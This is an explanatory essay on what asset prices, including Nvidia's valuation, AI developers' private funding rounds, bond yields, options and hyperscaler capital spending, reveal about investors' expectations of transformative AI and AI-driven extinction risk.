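# Market valuations as evidence about AI's impact and its dangers

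## What can a market price say about the future?

Financial markets put prices today on money that people will receive later, so economists study those prices to learn what investors expect. Since late 2022 they have done this for artificial intelligence (AI), and the evidence points in two directions. Shares in AI companies sell at prices that suggest very large future profits. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia had a market value above $4 trillion by October 2025. Bond markets show less sign that investors expect dramatic change. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction within a few decades. They wrote that either investors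 were making an enormous mistake or people who expected such AI soon should probably think again. People can cite high share prices as proof that AI will be powerful enough to worry about or as proof of hype, and they can cite low interest rates as a reason to relax or as a sign that investors have not thought about the matter.

### From future payments to a price

An investor who buys an asset gives up some spending now in return for payments later. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the first chapter of a textbook on asset pricing, starts from that trade. The investor goes on buying until the satisfaction lost by spending a little less today equals the satisfaction expected from the extra payment. What counts is how large the payment will be, how likely it is, and how much the investor will want the money when it comes. Economists write the result as

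P = E[M × Y]

P is the price today. Y is the payment, which may vary across possible futures, or "states". M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a future state, adjusted for time and risk. "Stochastic" means that M varies from state to state. E is the average over all states, weighted by probability. An asset that pays on many dates is worth the sum of such terms, one for each date.

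M is high in states where people are poor, because an extra dollar helps people more when they have less money. The simplest models set M = β × u′(C₁)/u′(C₀), where C₀ is consumption today, C₁ is consumption in the future state, u′ is the satisfaction from one more unit of consumption, and β is slightly below one to reflect impatience.

Suppose next year will bring either a boom or a slump, each with a probability of 50 percent. People will consume a fifth more than today in the boom and a fifth less in the slump. Let β be 0.96, and let the satisfaction from an extra dollar be inversely proportional to consumption, a common textbook assumption. M is then 0.96/1.2 = 0.8 in the boom and 0.96/0.8 = 1.2 in the slump. A contract that pays $100 only in the boom costs 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 = $40. A contract that pays $100 only in the slump costs 0.5 × 1.2 × $100 = $60, which is 50 percent more for the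 same payment at the same odds. A bond that pays $100 in either case costs $40 + $60 = $100, so the interest rate in this example happens to be zero.

Someone who read the $60 as a 60 percent chance of a slump would be off by ten percentage points and could not detect the error from the price alone, because a 75 percent chance with M at 0.8 also gives $60. A price is a probability multiplied by a valuation, and separating them requires either other data or an assumption about M.

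Analysts publish "market-based probabilities", calculated by dividing the price of a dollar in one state by the sum of such prices over all states. In the example this gives the misleading 60 percent. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), in *Market-Based Probabilities*, defend the practice at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis as a guide to policy. A household may pay a lot to insure against a flood or a lost job that it considers highly unlikely, and they argue that a policymaker should give bad outcomes the same extra weight. They accept that the numbers may forecast poorly, but banks use the same kind of arithmetic to turn interest-rate contracts into odds on the next central bank decision. D'Amico, an economist at the Chicago Fed, warned MNI, a financial news service, against taking those raw quotes "at face value", since they mix expectations with a premium for risk.

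AI shares could be priced highly even if a breakthrough in AI is unlikely. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), whose main text AI agents wrote from the economist's outline, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. In its numerical example, a sudden breakthrough raises total consumption by half but halves the typical investor's share of it. That investor's consumption falls by a quarter, which makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable to them. A one percent chance of such a breakthrough in each period is then enough to roughly double the price-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to that of other shares. The example illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how many investors buy AI shares for this reason.

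In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out that M would be zero if extinction left nobody alive to spend, and perhaps also in a "post-scarcity" economy where everyone can consume without limit. Payments in such states add nothing to any price, so nobody can buy a contract that gains value from extinction the way the slump contract gains from a slump. If the example includes a 10 percent chance of extinction, with boom and slump at 45 percent each, the two contracts fall to $36 and $54. Their ratio stays the same, so comparing them would reveal nothing about the new danger. The bond's price does fall, to $90, and the argument from interest rates relies on this effect.

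M is also hard to pin down. *Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell 2014), a survey of the research behind the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, shows how much M must vary to explain the extra return that investors earn on shares. On typical figures, its standard deviation must be at least 0.39. In the simplest model, M's standard deviation equals people's risk aversion (how strongly they dislike swings in consumption) times the standard deviation of consumption growth. The latter is only about 0.01, so risk aversion would have to be around 40. For their main estimates of what bond yields imply about AI, Chow and colleagues set this parameter at 1, and Andrews and Farboodi set it at 2. These choices are conventional, and the mismatch does not make the estimates worthless, but any error in the assumed M carries over into the estimate of what investors believe.

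### Why prices may pool information well

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so no one can reliably profit by trading on it. The economist Eugene Fama introduced the term in 1965, and in a 1970 survey he called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He conceded that this definition was too general to test as it stood.

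The case for the hypothesis rests on self-interest. Traders who learn that a share is worth more than its price will buy it until the purchase no longer looks profitable, and traders with bad news will sell. The price can therefore combine what thousands of people know, even if none of them publishes it. Because mistakes cost money, traders who know little have a reason to bet small, and rich traders have a reason to pay for research. Chow and colleagues roughly describe the result as an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. It leaves out people with no money in the market, however strong their opinions about AI.

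Researchers have documented the speed of this process better than anything else about it. Their main tool is the event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around the dates when a kind of news arrives. Fama and three co-authors gave it its modern form in 1969. They removed the movement of the overall stock market and averaged over many events, so that the effects of unrelated news tended to cancel out. According to Campbell, the large body of later research finds that many kinds of news move prices immediately, with no further drift. Earnings announcements are the best-known exception. Prices tended to keep moving in the same direction afterward, though this drift has weakened in recent years, perhaps because traders learned to exploit it.

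This is good evidence that investors can weigh news whose meaning becomes clear within days or months, but much weaker evidence that they can weigh an unprecedented event thirty years away. Chow and colleagues list testing market forecasts over longer horizons as future work.

### Hard to beat is not the same as correct

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported a debate in which the behavioral economist Richard Thaler accused defenders of the efficient-market hypothesis of a logical fallacy. Thaler divided the hypothesis into two claims. The first, "No Free Lunch", is that nobody can easily predict prices, so making money is difficult, and the second, "The Price Is Right", is that prices match the true worth of the assets. Thaler largely accepted the first claim, and the economist Burton Malkiel had evidence for it. The best funds of 1998 and 1999 did three times as well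 as the S&P 500 share index, and then three times worse in 2000 and 2001. But fund managers' failure to beat the market does not show that market prices were right in 1999.

A price can be far off and still hard to beat if nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. A wrong price can also persist because betting against it is too costly or risky, which Barberis and Thaler, in *A Survey of Behavioral Finance*, call limits to arbitrage. Chow and colleagues rely on market efficiency more than most, but even they say that the current price of a security is "almost certainly wrong" and defend it only as the best available guess.

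In 1981, Robert Shiller tested whether a share index could be the best possible forecast of future dividends, marked down at a constant discount rate (the yearly rate at which investors mark down money they will receive later). If it were, the index should vary less than the dividends it forecasts, since a forecast leaves out the surprises. Shiller found that it varied much more. Critics attacked the statistics, and in 1987 Campbell and Shiller rebuilt the test to meet the objection and still found too much volatility. The result refutes the combination of rational forecasts and a constant discount rate. If the discount rate changes over time, prices can swing without anyone having made an error.

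Fama had already described this difficulty, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. Every test of market efficiency also tests an assumed model of M. The dispute about AI has the same problem. If long-term interest rates stay low, one possible explanation is that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy. Another is that they do expect it, but economists have the wrong model of how that expectation affects rates. A third is that investors are mistaken.

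### What the different assets pay

| Asset | What the holder receives |
|---|---|
| Share | Dividends, plus whatever the share fetches on resale |
| Stake from a private funding round | The same kind of claim, on a company that no stock exchange lists |
| Government bond | Fixed sums of money on fixed dates |
| TIPS | Payments from the US Treasury that rise with inflation |
| Put option | A payment if an asset's price falls below a set level before a set date |

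A company's valuation is its total worth, as implied by its share price or latest private funding round. If investors pay $1 billion for 1 percent of a company, its valuation is $100 billion. The reasons for trusting a market price apply only weakly to a private round, where a few buyers negotiate at one moment and skeptics have no easy way to bet against them. In an appendix to their essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that public share indexes would not reflect investors' expectations of a breakthrough from OpenAI alone, because the company then had no publicly traded shares.

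Bonds are simpler because the payment is the same in every state where anyone is there to collect it. With Y fixed at one unit of consumption, the pricing equation becomes P = E[M], so the bond's price depends only on the average of M. A share price also depends on guesses about profits, which is why Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds for their study. Investors usually quote a bond's yield, the yearly return that its price implies. For example, a bond that costs $50 and pays $100 in thirty years yields about 2.3 percent. Part of the yield on an ordinary bond compensates for expected inflation. TIPS remove that part, so their yields are the most direct measure of the real interest rate, the rate after expected inflation. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because TIPS yields also contain premiums for risk and for the difficulty of selling quickly.

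Put options are an imperfect instrument for studying fear. A put on a broad share index pays in crashes, when M is high, so its price tends to overstate the odds of a crash, as the $60 contract did. Feldman and colleagues also report that investors trade very few of the options that would be informative about extreme outcomes, and that the Minneapolis Fed extrapolates that part of its estimates.

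### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky proposed this definition in 2016, when he ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It is too loose to put into an equation, so each study uses a narrower one. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses two. "Aligned" transformative AI acts in line with human values and pushes growth in world output above 30 percent a year, while "unaligned" AI causes human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi require only a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. The economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca means AI that can automate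 most human labor, and growth in the paper's model rises from 2 percent to 11 percent.

The differences affect what a price can show. At 30 percent growth the world economy doubles in under three years, and at 11 percent in under seven. Either would surely qualify as a second industrial revolution, but a study with a 30 percent threshold would not count the slower one. If prices show that investors rule out 30 percent growth, those investors could still expect changes larger than any in living memory, and could even more easily expect large profits at a few companies.

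The choice also matters for disasters. Chow and colleagues count AI as "unaligned" only if it causes human extinction, so a catastrophe that kills many people and ruins the survivors doesn't qualify. In the pricing equation, M is very high for impoverished survivors, who would value a safe payment enormously, and zero if nobody survives. Fear of a ruinous disaster can therefore raise the price of a safe bond, while fear of extinction lowers it. If an investor fears both, the price might stay about the same.

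## What do the valuations of AI companies imply about AI's expected impact?

To find out what a valuation implies, an analyst can run the pricing argument backwards, from the price to the profits that would justify it. The relevant profits are free cash flow, the money left for a company's owners after it has paid for its costs and its investments. Suppose free cash flow will be F next year and will then grow at a rate g forever. Investors who require a yearly return of r will pay

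V = F/(1 + r) + F(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + F(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = F/(r − g)

provided that r is greater than g. The single rate r takes the place of the stochastic discount factor, so it has to cover both waiting and risk. Rearranging gives F = V × (r − g). At a required return of 10 percent and perpetual growth of 4 percent, a company worth $5 trillion needs free cash flow of $5 trillion × 0.06 = $300 billion next year.

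That is a little under 1 percent of the yearly output of the United States. The figure depends heavily on r. It falls to $200 billion if investors accept a return of 8 percent and rises to $400 billion if they want 12 percent. Growth of 4 percent, which includes inflation, is ordinary. *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, a set of slides from late 2025 by the New York University finance professor Aswath Damodaran, uses the same figure for the long-run growth of the whole economy. A company can therefore be worth $5 trillion if it becomes extremely profitable and then grows only as fast as the economy.

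### Nvidia's price and Nvidia's profits

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that train and run AI, closed with a market value of $4.93 trillion on October 30, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026). It reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended five days earlier. At that rate, it would earn $261 billion a year. Profit would have to rise by 15 percent to reach the $300 billion in the example, and it had doubled over the previous year.

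The formula uses free cash flow, which was much lower than profit. For the six months to late July, Nvidia (2026) reported net income of $118.0 billion but free cash flow of only $69.9 billion. About $23.7 billion of the income, before tax, came from gains on shares in other companies, which bring in no cash until Nvidia sells them. Customers' unpaid bills grew by $24.6 billion, and inventories by $10.2 billion. At that rate, free cash flow was about $140 billion a year and would have to more than double. But unpaid bills and inventories grow quickly when sales do, so the gap between profit and free cash flow should narrow if growth slows to 4 percent. Profit excluding the share gains is therefore probably the better guide to the steady state that the formula describes.

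Nvidia's valuation swung widely in autumn 2026. In early October, Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reported that its share price was at a record high but near its lowest in several years relative to profits. By November 20, after a sell-off in AI shares and the resignation of chief executive Jensen Huang, the company was worth $3.03 trillion. The board reinstated Huang, and the shares rose 31.5 percent on November 23, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026) put the closing value at $3.985 trillion. About a quarter of that value was added after Huang's return was announced, according to Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026). AI's abilities had not changed over that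 weekend, so it would be unwise to treat the last trillion dollars of Nvidia's valuation as a forecast about AI.

For a valuation of $3.985 trillion, the formula requires $239 billion next year. Nvidia's net income over the latest four quarters was about $226 billion, including the share gains. Investors who paid that price needed to expect only that customers would keep buying AI chips at roughly the current rate and profit margin for a very long time, not that AI would cause an industrial revolution. That is still a strong expectation, because 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers, and much of that comes from a few companies in the middle of a building boom.

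Damodaran extends the calculation from profit to revenue, because accounting choices distort revenue less and analysts can compare it with the size of a market. He assumes that investors require a 9 percent annual return from Nvidia. At a $5 trillion valuation and 4 percent annual growth, they need $250 billion in cash next year. Nvidia had been earning about 64 percent a year on its shareholders' capital, so it needs to reinvest very little of its profit to grow, and net income of roughly $267 billion would be enough. Because Nvidia kept 53 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it would need about $503 billion in revenue next year, equivalent to $483 billion in the current year.

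The required revenue is higher if Nvidia takes five years to reach it. If shareholders receive 2 percent a year in cash while they wait, the other 7 percent of their return must come from a higher share price. The company must then be worth about $7 trillion at the end of the five years, which requires revenue of $678 billion. When Nvidia was valued at $4.3 trillion, Damodaran calculated that its revenue would have to grow by about 26 percent a year until 2030 to justify that price. He considered this possible and plausible, but not probable given increasing competition.

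A year later, Nvidia's quarterly revenue was up 103 percent. The company projected revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is an annual rate of $520 billion, above the $483 billion. Yet Nvidia's valuation in late November 2026 was close to what it had been a year earlier. Investors were paying about the same for twice the profit, which suggests that many of them doubt the profit will last.

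### Companies without a traded share price

The developers of the best-known AI models look very different. Damodaran lists their valuations as of November 2025, and the table shows them beside Nvidia's a year later. The last column gives the formula's results at 10 percent and 4 percent.

| Company | Valuation | Revenue, previous 12 months | Valuation ÷ revenue | Free cash flow required next year |
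|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (November 2026) | $3,985 billion | $362 billion | 11 | $239 billion |
| OpenAI (November 2025) | $500 billion | $13 billion | 38 | $30 billion |
| Anthropic (November 2025) | $350 billion | $7 billion | 50 | $21 billion |
| xAI (November 2025) | $230 billion | $3.2 billion, including the social network X | 72 | $14 billion |

For each of the three developers, the required cash flow was more than twice its revenue, so investors were paying for growth that had not happened yet. If OpenAI's shareholders received nothing for five years, the company would then have to be worth $805 billion to give them a 10 percent return, and it would need free cash flow of $48 billion a year. Nvidia earned more than that in a single quarter of 2026. So even these extreme ratios require only that each developer become very successful, not that the economy be transformed.

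The valuations of private companies are also weaker evidence than Nvidia's, because a few buyers set the price and skeptics have little influence on it. The most optimistic investors tend to win the deal, and some have reasons to invest besides the return on their shares. Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, invested in the Anthropic round that produced the $350 billion figure. Nvidia sells AI chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so either could gain from a well-funded AI developer even if the developer's shares did poorly.

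Headline valuations can also overstate what a private company is worth, because new investors often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. The headline figure is the price of a preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares, as if every share carried this right. Suppose investors pay $10 billion for 2 percent of a company, for a headline valuation of $500 billion, and the company is equally likely to end up worth $500 billion or $10 billion. In the good case their stake is worth $10 billion, and in the bad case they take the whole $10 billion that is left. They break even either way, so the price is fair to them, but the company's expected worth is only $255 billion, about half the headline figure. An ordinary 2 percent stake, which pays nothing in the bad case, would be worth $5 billion. Real terms vary and this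 example is extreme, but the bias is upward and is largest for companies that could plausibly fail.

### Two attempts to forecast AI from Nvidia's share price

In 2024 and 2025, people interested in the speed of AI progress tried to extend the backward calculation from Nvidia's profits to AI itself. The 2024 attempt used spending on chips to estimate the value of AI software. If data center owners spend $100 billion on graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and each chip lasts four years, the owners must earn at least $25 billion a year from them to recover the purchase price. They must earn more to cover electricity and other equipment and make a profit. Software companies that rent the chips must charge more still, and their customers presumably get more value than they pay for. The 2024 conclusion was that Nvidia's share price was consistent with AI software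 creating a few trillion dollars of value, a couple of percent of world output, but not with AI soon automating a large fraction of jobs.

To put dates on this, the exercise assumed that Nvidia's revenue would keep growing at its five-year average of about 35 percent a year, which was far too low. Nvidia had revenue of $130.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and at 35 percent growth it would have had $238 billion two years later. If the company meets its projection for the final quarter, the actual figure will be about $424 billion. The same arithmetic now gives much larger numbers for software. Nvidia's data center sales run at about $430 billion a year, so if purchases continue at this rate and chips last four years, their owners will eventually need $430 billion a year to cover the cost of the chips alone.

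The 2025 exercise tried to estimate how many GPUs the world would make. Stock analysts then expected Nvidia to have sales of about $250 billion in 2027. If 92 percent of that came from GPUs at $18,000 each, and Nvidia had 80 percent of the market, world output would be

$250 billion × 0.92 ÷ $18,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 16 million GPUs

Nvidia passed the $250 billion one year early. The estimates for later dates had to rely on the share price and were almost useless, ranging from 15 million to 250 million GPUs a year by 2030 and from 30 million to 30 billion by 2035. These ranges came from plausible inputs: required returns of 10 to 13 percent, chip prices that either held steady or fell by 30 percent a year, and a final Nvidia market share of 20 to 90 percent.

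The range is so wide because two very different futures can produce the same profits. Nvidia may keep its near-monopoly and sell a moderate number of chips at very high margins. Or competitors may drive its margins down to those of an ordinary manufacturer while the market grows so large that Nvidia earns just as much. The second future has far more computing power, and presumably far more AI, but a shareholder would have no reason to prefer either one. Investors also need not have a single future in mind, since a small chance of a huge payoff can support the same share price as steady growth.

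### What the spending of the largest buyers implies

Most of Nvidia's revenue is somebody else's investment, and the buyers are also betting on AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from this spending. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72. They collected the capital spending of the five companies that build most AI data centers, in billions of dollars:

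| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The figures up to 2025 come from company accounts, and those for 2026 are mostly management forecasts. No company had published a forecast for 2027, so the figures for that year are estimates based on contracts and leases already signed. Total spending for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, and three quarters of it falls in 2026 and 2027, the two years that were forecast or estimated.

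They then ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to break even. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity doubles, it wants twice as many data centers. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing what wore out, which puts the original stock at $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. Let productivity jump by a factor x. In the first year the companies replace the old wear and expand the stock from 620 to 620x. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending is then

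620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x) = 2,452

which gives x ≈ 2.7. The estimate is fairly robust to the guess about 2027. If spending stayed at its 2026 level that year, x would be about 2.4.

This factor of 2.7 is Wachter and Wachter's central result, and it describes what managers must believe if they are acting sensibly. It does not measure AI's productivity, and they say the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data. They note that the inference could fail if managers are caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much optical fiber in the late 1990s. It could also fail if each company is spending as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. To test the second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive. The required jump ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to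 6.1 times for Oracle, so rivalry does not eliminate the implied boom, though the failure of some companies would leave less capital in use and less growth.

The jump of 2.7 times applies only to the AI sector, which the model puts at about 3 percent of US output before the boom. Almost tripling 3 percent of the economy adds about 5 percent to the whole. Spread over 2024 to 2030, that is 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. Wachter and Wachter contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's far lower estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years.

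The larger numbers in the paper depend on further booms, which the data don't cover. The paper assumes a 50 percent chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030, each as large as the first. It uses 50 percent because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. This produces three scenarios, called moderate, transformative and singularity. "Transformative" means exactly one additional boom.

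| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | AI's share of output | Extra cumulative growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Weighted by the assumed probabilities, the average extra growth is about 26 percent. If the yearly chance of a boom were 10 percent instead of 50, the average would be between 8 and 9 percent, and an investor could not tell from the spending data which of the two is right. Only the 5 in the range from 5 to 58 is directly connected to what companies are spending. The paper cites forecasts of AI progress that are spread over decades, which support the claim of great uncertainty but not the particular number.

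None of the scenarios reaches the 30 percent annual growth that Chow and colleagues used as a threshold. Even 58 percent over seven years is less than 7 percent a year. That would still be dramatic, since output per person rose 70 percent over eighty years during Britain's first industrial revolution, according to the paper. But it would fall short of what some AI executives predict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million additional workers producing $175,000 each, or $52 trillion a year, and find that producing that much would take about three further booms, one more than in their most extreme scenario.

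The paper uses share prices only for the period after 2030. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies paid dividends equal to 1.06 percent of their share price. The authors add an assumed 5 percent premium for the risk of holding shares to the 2.7 percent yield on thirty-year TIPS, and round the result to a required real return of 8 percent. The formula at the start of this section then implies that dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year after inflation. If AI booms supply that growth, and each adds 169 percent to the sector's productivity, the probability of a boom must be 0.07 ÷ 1.69, or about 4 percent a year. At that rate, there is a 44 percent chance of no boom in twenty years.

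This last step is the weakest part of the paper. It treats the growth investors expect from the whole share index as the growth of the AI sector, although much of the index has little to do with AI. The 5 percent reward for risk is also an assumption, and at 3 percent the implied probability falls to under 3 percent a year. The estimate uses dividends and leaves out share buybacks, which are now the main way some companies pay their owners. Nvidia spent $39.0 billion on buybacks in half a year, compared with $6.3 billion on dividends. Counting buybacks would lower the growth that share prices require. Wachter and Wachter call the estimate back-of-the-envelope and say it is less certain than their near-term results.

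Adding booms to the model raises interest rates only slightly. With risk aversion set at 3, the safe real rate is 3.6 percent without AI and 4.2 percent in the limit where AI is the entire economy. People who expect to be richer save less, which pushes the rate up. But the booms may never come, and cautious people keep saving because they give most weight to the futures without them. The extra return that investors demand from shares rises much more, from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If this is right, investors could expect a great deal from AI while long-term interest rates change little.

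### Adding the companies together

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies are spending sensibly and infer how productive AI must be. Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of the investment bank Goldman Sachs instead examine whether the profits needed to justify the valuations are believable. Annie Lowrey described their note to clients in The Atlantic in July 2026, in a passage that NextDraft's *The Ante Establishment* quotes. She reports that AI-linked companies had gained $27 trillion in value over three years, equal to 36 percent of the value of the US stock market. By her account, Wilson and Chang accept that future earnings could justify this gain, but only under "Panglossian" expectations about profits.

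With a discount rate of 10 percent and growth of 4 percent, the formula implies that a gain of $27 trillion requires about $1.6 trillion of additional free cash flow next year, or roughly 5 percent of US output, and more if investors have to wait. Some of the gain surely has causes other than AI, and these companies sell all over the world. Even so, the requirement is far larger than the $300 billion that a single $5 trillion company needs.

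In Wachter and Wachter's model, capital receives a third of output. If the owners of AI companies receive that share of the sector's output and pay for replacement equipment out of it, they would be left with about $0.35 trillion a year in the moderate scenario, $0.9 trillion in the transformative one and $2.5 trillion in the singularity one. This rough comparison puts the $1.6 trillion between the last two. Nvidia's owners keep more than half of its revenue, and if the whole sector had similar margins, it would need considerably less output to leave its owners with $1.6 trillion. But Nvidia's high prices are costs to its customers, whose shares are also part of the $27 trillion.

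Damodaran had made a similar point about the developers of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. In late 2025 investors valued ownership of these models at a total of $1.5 trillion or more, while combined revenue was less than $100 billion. He calls this a "big market delusion". Each company's price may be plausible if that company wins, but the market is not big enough for all of them to win. On this view, a high total valuation can exaggerate what investors expect from AI, because each group of shareholders is counting on some of the same customers.

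## Why is a share price an ambiguous signal of AI's impact?

Investors may value a company at $1 trillion because they are certain that it is worth that much, or because they see a 10 percent chance that it will be worth $10 trillion and a 90 percent chance that it will be worth nothing. Leaving aside the adjustment for risk, both beliefs lead to the same price, but they are very different beliefs about AI. Investors with the first belief expect a solid business, while those with the second expect it to fail but see some chance that it will become more valuable than any company has yet been.

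### What option prices can add

Option prices can sometimes distinguish the two cases. A call option pays the amount by which an asset's price exceeds a set level, the strike, on a set date. Suppose everyone will know in two years how each company has turned out, and that there is a two-year call on each entire company with a strike of $2 trillion. The call on the safe company will pay nothing, so it is worthless. The call on the risky one has a 10 percent chance of paying $8 trillion, so it is worth about $800 billion.

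An analyst can use the prices of two call options to estimate the probability that a share will end above a given price. Someone who buys a call with a strike of $275 and sells one with a strike of $280 will collect $5 if the share ends above $280 and nothing if it ends below $275. The cost of the pair, divided by $5, is roughly the market-based probability that the share will end above $280. In 2024, when Nvidia's shares cost about $124, calls expiring in December 2026 cost $15.00 at the lower strike and $14.50 at the higher one. The pair therefore cost $0.50, which implies a probability of about 10 percent that the shares would end above $280, more than double their price at the time.

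Repeating this for every pair of neighboring strikes gives a full distribution of future prices. *Arbitrage-Free Implied Volatility Surface Reconstruction via Additive Martingales* (2026) does this for Nvidia to test a statistical technique for filling the gaps between traded options. Some rival techniques produced negative probabilities, particularly for one-year Nvidia options, so the results can depend heavily on the method. According to the paper, its estimates of large losses should not be read as forecasts, because option prices include a charge for risk.

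Most other work on options for AI shares covers only the coming days or months. In *Nvidia shares set for $280 billion price swing after earnings, options show*, Matthews reported in August 2026 that traders expected the shares to move 5.4 percent on the day after Nvidia's results. OptionMetrics, a data company, uses options with five days left to run to measure the risk of a crash in the shares of the ten largest US companies. Entropic Thoughts, a blog, used longer-dated options to estimate the chance that Nvidia's share price would fall to $100 during 2026. Nobody appears to have used option prices to estimate how strongly investors believe in transformative AI.

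It would be difficult to use option prices to tell the two companies apart, because options expire too soon. If the risky company's fate becomes clear only in 2040, its valuation in two years may still be close to $1 trillion, and a two-year call on it would then cost little more than one on the safe company. Shares could also double without any transformation, as Nvidia's have done before. OpenAI, whose success might be the most informative, has no publicly traded options.

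### Gains that go to customers

AI could transform the economy while AI companies earn little. If several developers sell similar models, they will undercut one another, and customers will receive most of the benefit through lower prices. Competition therefore lowers developers' share prices for any given level of economic impact. Nationalizing the developers or taxing them heavily would also lower their share prices.

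Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of an innovation's value to society over its whole life. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, compared profit margins with productivity growth in US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Margins rose slightly when productivity grew faster. From the size of that response, Nordhaus inferred that innovators keep about 7 percent of the savings from an innovation in its first year. Nordhaus assumed that this share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals copy the innovation or improve on it, which leaves less than 3 percent after five years. Other assumptions gave lifetime shares between 1.3 and 3.3 percent.

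AI-linked companies gained $27 trillion in value over three years. Assuming all of that gain is captured surplus, the benefits of AI would be worth $54 trillion if the companies kept half of them, and about $1,200 trillion if they kept 2.2 percent.

The second figure is surely too high, because Nordhaus counts only profits above the normal return on investment. AI companies have invested enormous sums and would earn some return on them even without any special advantage. The 2.2 percent is also an average, and drug companies with strong patents keep far more while farmers keep almost nothing. Econlib (2004) calls the small share unsurprising, since total corporate profits are only 10 or 15 percent of output, but questions whether anyone should "carve that figure in stone". The estimate still shows that a modest valuation is compatible with an enormous impact.

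Investors can also be right about a technology's importance but pay too much for shares because they overestimate how much of the gains companies will keep. Nordhaus estimated that if technology companies in the late 1990s could have kept 90 percent of the gains from faster innovation, their total value should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7 percent, it should have risen by $410 billion. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper, notes that overestimating this share might explain part of the dot-com bubble.

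### Growth, uncertainty and extinction

Faster growth can also lower share prices, because people who expect to be richer save less and the discount rate rises. Without risk, the simplest model puts the real interest rate at

r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is risk aversion. If profits across the economy also grow at g, investors will pay 1/(r − g) for each dollar of next year's profit. Suppose ρ is 2 percent and γ is 2. With 2 percent growth, the interest rate is 6 percent and investors pay $25. If they come to expect 5 percent growth, the interest rate rises to 12 percent and they pay only $14.29. Share prices fall 43 percent even though investors expect larger profits in every later year.

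The result depends on γ. If γ is 1, the value that Chow and colleagues chose, the two effects cancel and share prices don't move. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices. Economists disagree about the right value of γ, so they also disagree about whether news of a coming boom should lift the stock market.

AI companies can still do well if their profits grow faster than the economy. In the example with γ at 2, a company's own growth would have to rise from 2 to 8 percent to keep its price at $25. Because a change in interest rates affects all shares, comparing AI shares with other shares should be more informative than looking at the level of either. A comment on Chow and colleagues' appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, makes a related case for chip companies. Most of them are publicly traded, private competitors would struggle to displace them, and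 they have usually gained when people expected more demand for computers. This is a reasonable defense, but a relative price still can't show whether investors expect steady growth or see a small chance of a huge payoff.

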